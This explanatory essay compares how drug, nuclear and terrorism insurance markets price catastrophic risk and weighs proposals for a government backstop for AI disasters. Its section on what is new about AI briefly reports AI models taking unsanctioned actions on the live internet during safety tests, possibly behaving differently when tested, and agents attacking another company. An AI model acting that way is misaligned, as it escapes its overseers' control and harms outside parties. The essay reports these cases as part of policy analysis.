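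Merck's painkiller Vioxx brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003. In the company's APPROVe trial of about 2,600 people, those taking Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 for those taking a placebo. That is about one extra event a year for every 140 people taking the drug. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 and agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion, nearly two years of sales at the 2003 rate, to settle most of the American claims.

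Vioxx came close to meeting all five conditions. The harm was common enough for a trial to detect, Merck could afford the settlement, and patients could switch to other painkillers. Yet the drug was on sale for five years before Merck withdrew it, and patients could not have learned of the risk from its price. A trial of that size would have missed a side effect that affected 1 in 100,000 people.

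### Nuclear power

A reactor accident most endangers the people who live nearby, whether or not they buy the reactor's electricity. Customers far away have little selfish reason to pay for a safer reactor, so the danger can affect the price of electricity mainly through the owner's liability for an accident, which US law limits.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power and ensure that accident victims received some compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describe how it works for large commercial reactors.

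| Source of money | Amount per incident | When owners pay |
|---|---|---|
| Private liability insurance | $500 million per site | Every year, about $1.1 million on average for a site with one reactor |
| Shared fund from all 95 participating reactors | Up to about $158 million each, or $15.0 billion | Only after an accident, at most $24.7 million per reactor a year |
| Surcharge of 5% on the shared fund | Up to $7.9 million each, or about $750 million | Only after an accident |
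| Anything further | No fixed amount | Congress decides whether to provide relief |

The industry's liability therefore stops at about $16.3 billion per incident. Because of the yearly limit, the owners could take almost seven years to pay their full share.

No American nuclear accident has come close to the liability limit. Claims and legal costs from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 totaled about $71 million, well within the insurance available at the time. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, because each reactor's release counts as a separate incident.

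If losses from an accident at a large commercial reactor exceed the existing coverage, Congress has committed itself only to consider further relief, and the law doesn't specify where the money would come from. Victims could have to bear the excess. The government's promise is firmer for the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, whose liability it covers up to $16.6 billion. Supporters of an AI backstop sometimes overstate the commitment for commercial reactors. Trout and colleagues, for example, describe the government as covering the top layer of nuclear losses.

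A private insurer that charges $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover and expects at least to break even must think the chance of a full payout in any year is below about 1 in 450. But as with a capped AI policy, the premium doesn't depend on how far the damage would exceed the limit.

Economists have tried to estimate what the price leaves out, the extra premium that nuclear plant owners would pay if they had to insure against all the damage. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit*, started from premiums for the first $160 million of cover and the regulator's estimate of the chance of a worst-case loss. They fitted a curve through these points to estimate how likely losses of other sizes were. In a comment under the same title, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and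 overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* used engineering studies of how likely accidents are and how much damage they would do. It warns that its 2008 figure is not a precise estimate.

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, for the years before 1982 | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell, highest later figure, in 2001 dollars | $33 million |
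| The $33 million after the correction by Heyes and Liston-Heyes | About $3–8 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | About $600,000 |

The estimates use different years' dollars and different liability limits, but those differences can't account for most of the gap. For a reactor that produces 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, $33 million would add about 0.4 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour, while the Budget Office's $600,000 would add less than a hundredth of a cent.

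In the magazine Regulation (2002), Anthony Heyes, who co-wrote the correction, called both his own estimate and the one he corrected unreliable. The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the true chance of a disaster and has set the premium accordingly. Heyes thought no such person existed and called this "symmetric ignorance". His warning also applies to AI. If insurers published the premium for a $50 million AI policy, an economist could fit a similar curve and read off a price for a trillion-dollar disaster, but the result would depend almost entirely on the shape the economist chose for the curve.

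The limit also weakens the owner's reasons to be careful. Suppose a safety measure lowers the yearly chance of a $90 billion accident by 1 in a million. The public gains $90,000 a year in avoided expected damage, while the owner's expected payment to the shared fund falls by about $166. The owner would also lose the plant and its reputation in an accident. If these are worth $10 billion (an invented figure), the measure saves the owner another $10,000, still only a ninth of the public's gain. Safety inspectors therefore have to require many of the precautions that liability doesn't make worthwhile for the owner.

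### Terrorism insurance

Before September 11, 2001, American property insurers generally covered terrorism without charging separately for it. After the attacks they added exclusions, and property premiums rose by about 5%. Many bank loans required borrowers to have insurance that they could no longer get, and Trout and colleagues report that the shortage grounded commercial aircraft and halted large construction projects. Insurers had gone from charging roughly nothing for terrorism cover to not offering it, without ever setting a price based on a useful estimate of the risk. Most policies that might cover AI losses still neither explicitly include nor exclude them, so the price of covering an AI disaster could change just as abruptly.

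Governments intervened to bring insurers back. Britain had already set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurance pool, in 1993 after IRA bombs in the City of London drove reinsurers out of the market. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. Under the 2019 renewal, an insurer first pays claims equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance the programme covers. The government then pays 80% of the rest, up to a combined limit of $100 billion for insurers and government.

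For example, an insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $3 billion in claims from an attack would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $2.8 billion, or $760 million in total. The government would pay the other $2.24 billion. It can later recover some of this through surcharges on policyholders, but it charges insurers nothing in advance, so the premium for terrorism cover mainly reflects the insurer's $760 million share. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made people less careful.

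Terrorism meets few of the five conditions. Attacks are rare, one attack can damage hundreds of insured buildings, and the people responsible will not pay for the damage. Insurers resumed covering terrorism because the government had taken over most of the largest losses, not because anyone had learned to predict attacks.

### Which market each kind of AI harm resembles

AI systems can do several kinds of harm, and no single market is a good comparison for all of them.

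| Condition | An error that harms one customer | A shared failure across many firms | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer bears much of the harm | Usually | Partly | Each buyer bears about one part in 8 billion |
| Losses are frequent enough to measure | Often | Not yet | No |
| Losses are largely independent | Mostly | No | No |
| The seller can pay | Usually, but contracts limit it | Only up to a point | No |
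| Safer substitutes exist | Often | Few, because three suppliers dominate | None that protects the buyer |
| Closest market | Cars and medicines | Terrorism and cyber insurance | None |

Buyers could eventually price ordinary AI errors much as they price a car's safety features. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information, which cost the airline C$812. A company can count such errors, compare suppliers and pay more for the system that makes fewer.

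The main obstacle is the contractual limit on liability. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that other model suppliers offer comparable terms. A company that pays $20,000 a year and suffers a $2 million loss could recover at most 1% of it. Major suppliers do indemnify customers against some copyright and other intellectual property claims, but generally not against claims for wrongful death, discrimination or fraud. OpenAI could afford to pay many of these claims, but its price doesn't cover them because it has not agreed to pay. Merck, by contrast, had no contract clause limiting its liability to patients.

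When a faulty update causes losses at thousands of firms at once, the customers still bear some of the harm, but an insurer can't spread the losses across its policyholders. Terrorism risk is a better comparison here than the risk of car accidents. The growth of cyber insurance gives more reason for optimism, though cyber insurers have also struggled with losses that hit many customers at once.

An AI disaster worse than a shared business failure but short of extinction could kill a great many outsiders while leaving governments and courts working. Nuclear power is the closest comparison, because in both cases most victims would have no contract with the company responsible, though the scale could be very different. If an AI-assisted attack killed a million people, a fund of $16.3 billion would provide $16,300 for each death, compared with a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $10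 million.

Markets for other hazardous goods, including nuclear power, offer no useful comparison for the risk of extinction, because they all depend on survivors who can sue, investigate the cause, raise premiums or buy something else next time.

### What is new about AI

Other risks partly share some of the supposedly unique features of AI risk. Nuclear accidents harm people who never used nuclear electricity, and terrorists adapt to the security they face. But AI differs from the four markets in ways that make its risk harder to price.

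An AI system can change after the customer has bought it. The supplier can replace the model or change its safeguards overnight, and the customer can give the same model new tools. Test results and accident records therefore go out of date quickly. A regulator who approves a pill, by contrast, can expect it to contain the same molecule next year. Modern cars also receive software updates, but these rarely give the car an entirely new use.

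An insurer that inspects a customer once a year can't keep up with how fast attackers now adapt. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that the time between a software flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026.

Unlike a car, pill or reactor, an AI system may try to get around its safeguards. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. An insurer can't rely on repeated tests of a system that may detect when it is being tested and behave differently.

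The harm can also reach people anywhere, whether or not they use AI. A nuclear insurer knows where the reactors are and who lives near them, but one supplier's model can run in thousands of businesses across dozens of countries, and an agent can break into a computer that belongs to none of them. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's agents attacked it. CSIS says Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for a full log of what the agents did and $100 million of computing power for defence, and that OpenAI has not agreed.

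### Proposals for an AI backstop

Several people have nevertheless proposed adapting the nuclear system. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Insurers would then have a financial reason to inspect the companies.

In September 2026, CSIS proposed that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop for AI catastrophes. Developers and their private insurers would pay first, an industry-wide fund would pay next, and the government would cover losses beyond that. CSIS puts the private layer at roughly $500 million and the industry fund in the low tens of billions. It attributes these figures to Trout and colleagues, who describe the proportions in their diagram as only illustrative. CSIS calls elsewhere in its paper for a backstop modelled on the terrorism programme, but in its final recommendation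 it prefers the nuclear model because companies keep more of their own money at risk.

The case for a government backstop is strongest for shared failures. Private insurers can't hold enough capital for them, and the wider economic losses from an uninsured disaster could far exceed the direct damage. Trout and colleagues estimate that $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP if frightened companies stopped using AI and insurers withdrew at the same time. If the government promised beforehand to cover such losses, insurers might stay in the market and victims might get their money sooner. In return, the government could demand, for example, better security or more openness about safety tests.

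CSIS accepts that the nuclear system can't simply be copied. Fewer than a hundred reactors operate at known sites under one federal regulator, and an accident usually begins in one place, whereas AI models run inside millions of business processes. This objection is weaker for the developers' own liability, since only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and a regulator could easily list them. But with so few companies, each would have to pay much more. A $15 billion fund divided among 95 reactors costs $158 million per reactor, while a $20 billion fund divided equally among five developers would cost each one $4 billion, and an accident that ruined one developer would leave only four to pay.

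The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe in advance. After the NotPetya cyber attack of 2017, Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in claimed losses, and they didn't settle until January 2024. After an AI disaster, lawyers could argue for just as long over whether the model, the customer's software or a criminal was the real cause. CSIS therefore wants Congress to specify the kind of failure, the size of the loss and the official who certifies it.

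CSIS would also collect data on AI incidents before setting the terms of the backstop. Collecting data first is sensible for shared failures of moderate size, but we will learn little about a disaster that kills a million people from even excellent data on false answers and failed payments. After decades of nuclear insurance premiums and small claims, economists' estimates of the value of the liability limit still differed by a factor of more than 50.

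### Whether a backstop would subsidise risk

The main objection to a backstop is that a company takes less care when someone else will pay for its largest mistakes. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey also argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI are exaggerated, which would make a backstop unnecessary. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would cost nothing because it would never pay out.

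That reply is wrong about the cost. In 2002, Heyes answered the same argument about nuclear power. He wrote that if the government offered to pay for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. A free guarantee likewise saves an AI developer money every year, and may lead the developer to take risks it would otherwise avoid.

Trout and colleagues point out that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net profit. That profit is weak evidence against a subsidy, because almost any fee is profitable until the first large claim.

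The usual reply to the objection is that the government could charge a fee that rises with the risk. In an invented example, a developer has $300 billion in assets, and its systems have a 0.1% chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage. It could halve that chance by spending $100 million a year, which would cut expected damage to society by $500 million a year. In this example, the backstop limits the developer's liability to $20.5 billion, all of which it would pay itself.

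| Arrangement | Developer's yearly gain from halving the risk | Would it pay $100 million to do so? |
|---|---|---|
| No backstop | $150 million | Yes |
| Backstop without a fee | About $10 million | No |
| Fee equal to the government's expected loss ($979.5 million) | $500 million | Yes |
| Fee at a fifth of that level | About $108 million | Yes |
| Fee at a tenth of that level | About $59 million | No |

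In this example the free backstop makes the world more dangerous, because the developer would have bought the safety measure without it. A fee solves the problem even if the government estimates the risk at a fifth of its true level, but the estimate could easily be wrong by more than a factor of five.

The fee also has to fall when the developer becomes safer. A flat charge of $979.5 million would raise plenty of money but give the developer no reason to spend $100 million on safety. Nuclear insurers adjust their premiums after inspections, so scaling a fee to risk is possible in principle. For AI, the government could set the fee using its classified tests of whether models can help with weapons or cyber attacks. Private insurers can't run these tests. A developer might still learn to do well on them without reducing the danger.

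Much of the damage to incentives in the example comes from limiting the developer's liability, not from promising to pay victims. The government could promise payment without limiting liability by compensating victims immediately and then recovering as much as possible from the developer. The developer would still have a $150 million incentive to be careful. Developers would probably object, since protection from unlimited claims is a large part of Price-Anderson's appeal to the nuclear industry.

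Refusing to create a government backstop might not remove the subsidy. Trout calls the carelessness of companies that expect a government rescue "charity hazard". If the government would step in after an AI catastrophe anyway, developers already have a free guarantee of uncertain size. Charging them a fee for an explicit guarantee could then make them more careful.

Political pressure may keep the fee too low. Congress expected the nuclear scheme to support a young industry for ten years, but has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until the end of 2065. The industry still regards the limits on liability as essential for building new reactors. AI companies could make the same argument, and they have much more money to promote it.

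A fee could put a price on harm that no fund could compensate. In the first worked example, the yearly social cost of the danger was $8 per user. A government could charge that amount even if it could not pay $80 trillion after a disaster, because the fee makes the developer account for the harm before it happens. The fee would then be a tax rather than an insurance premium, and officials would have to choose the probability used to set it without a market price to guide them.
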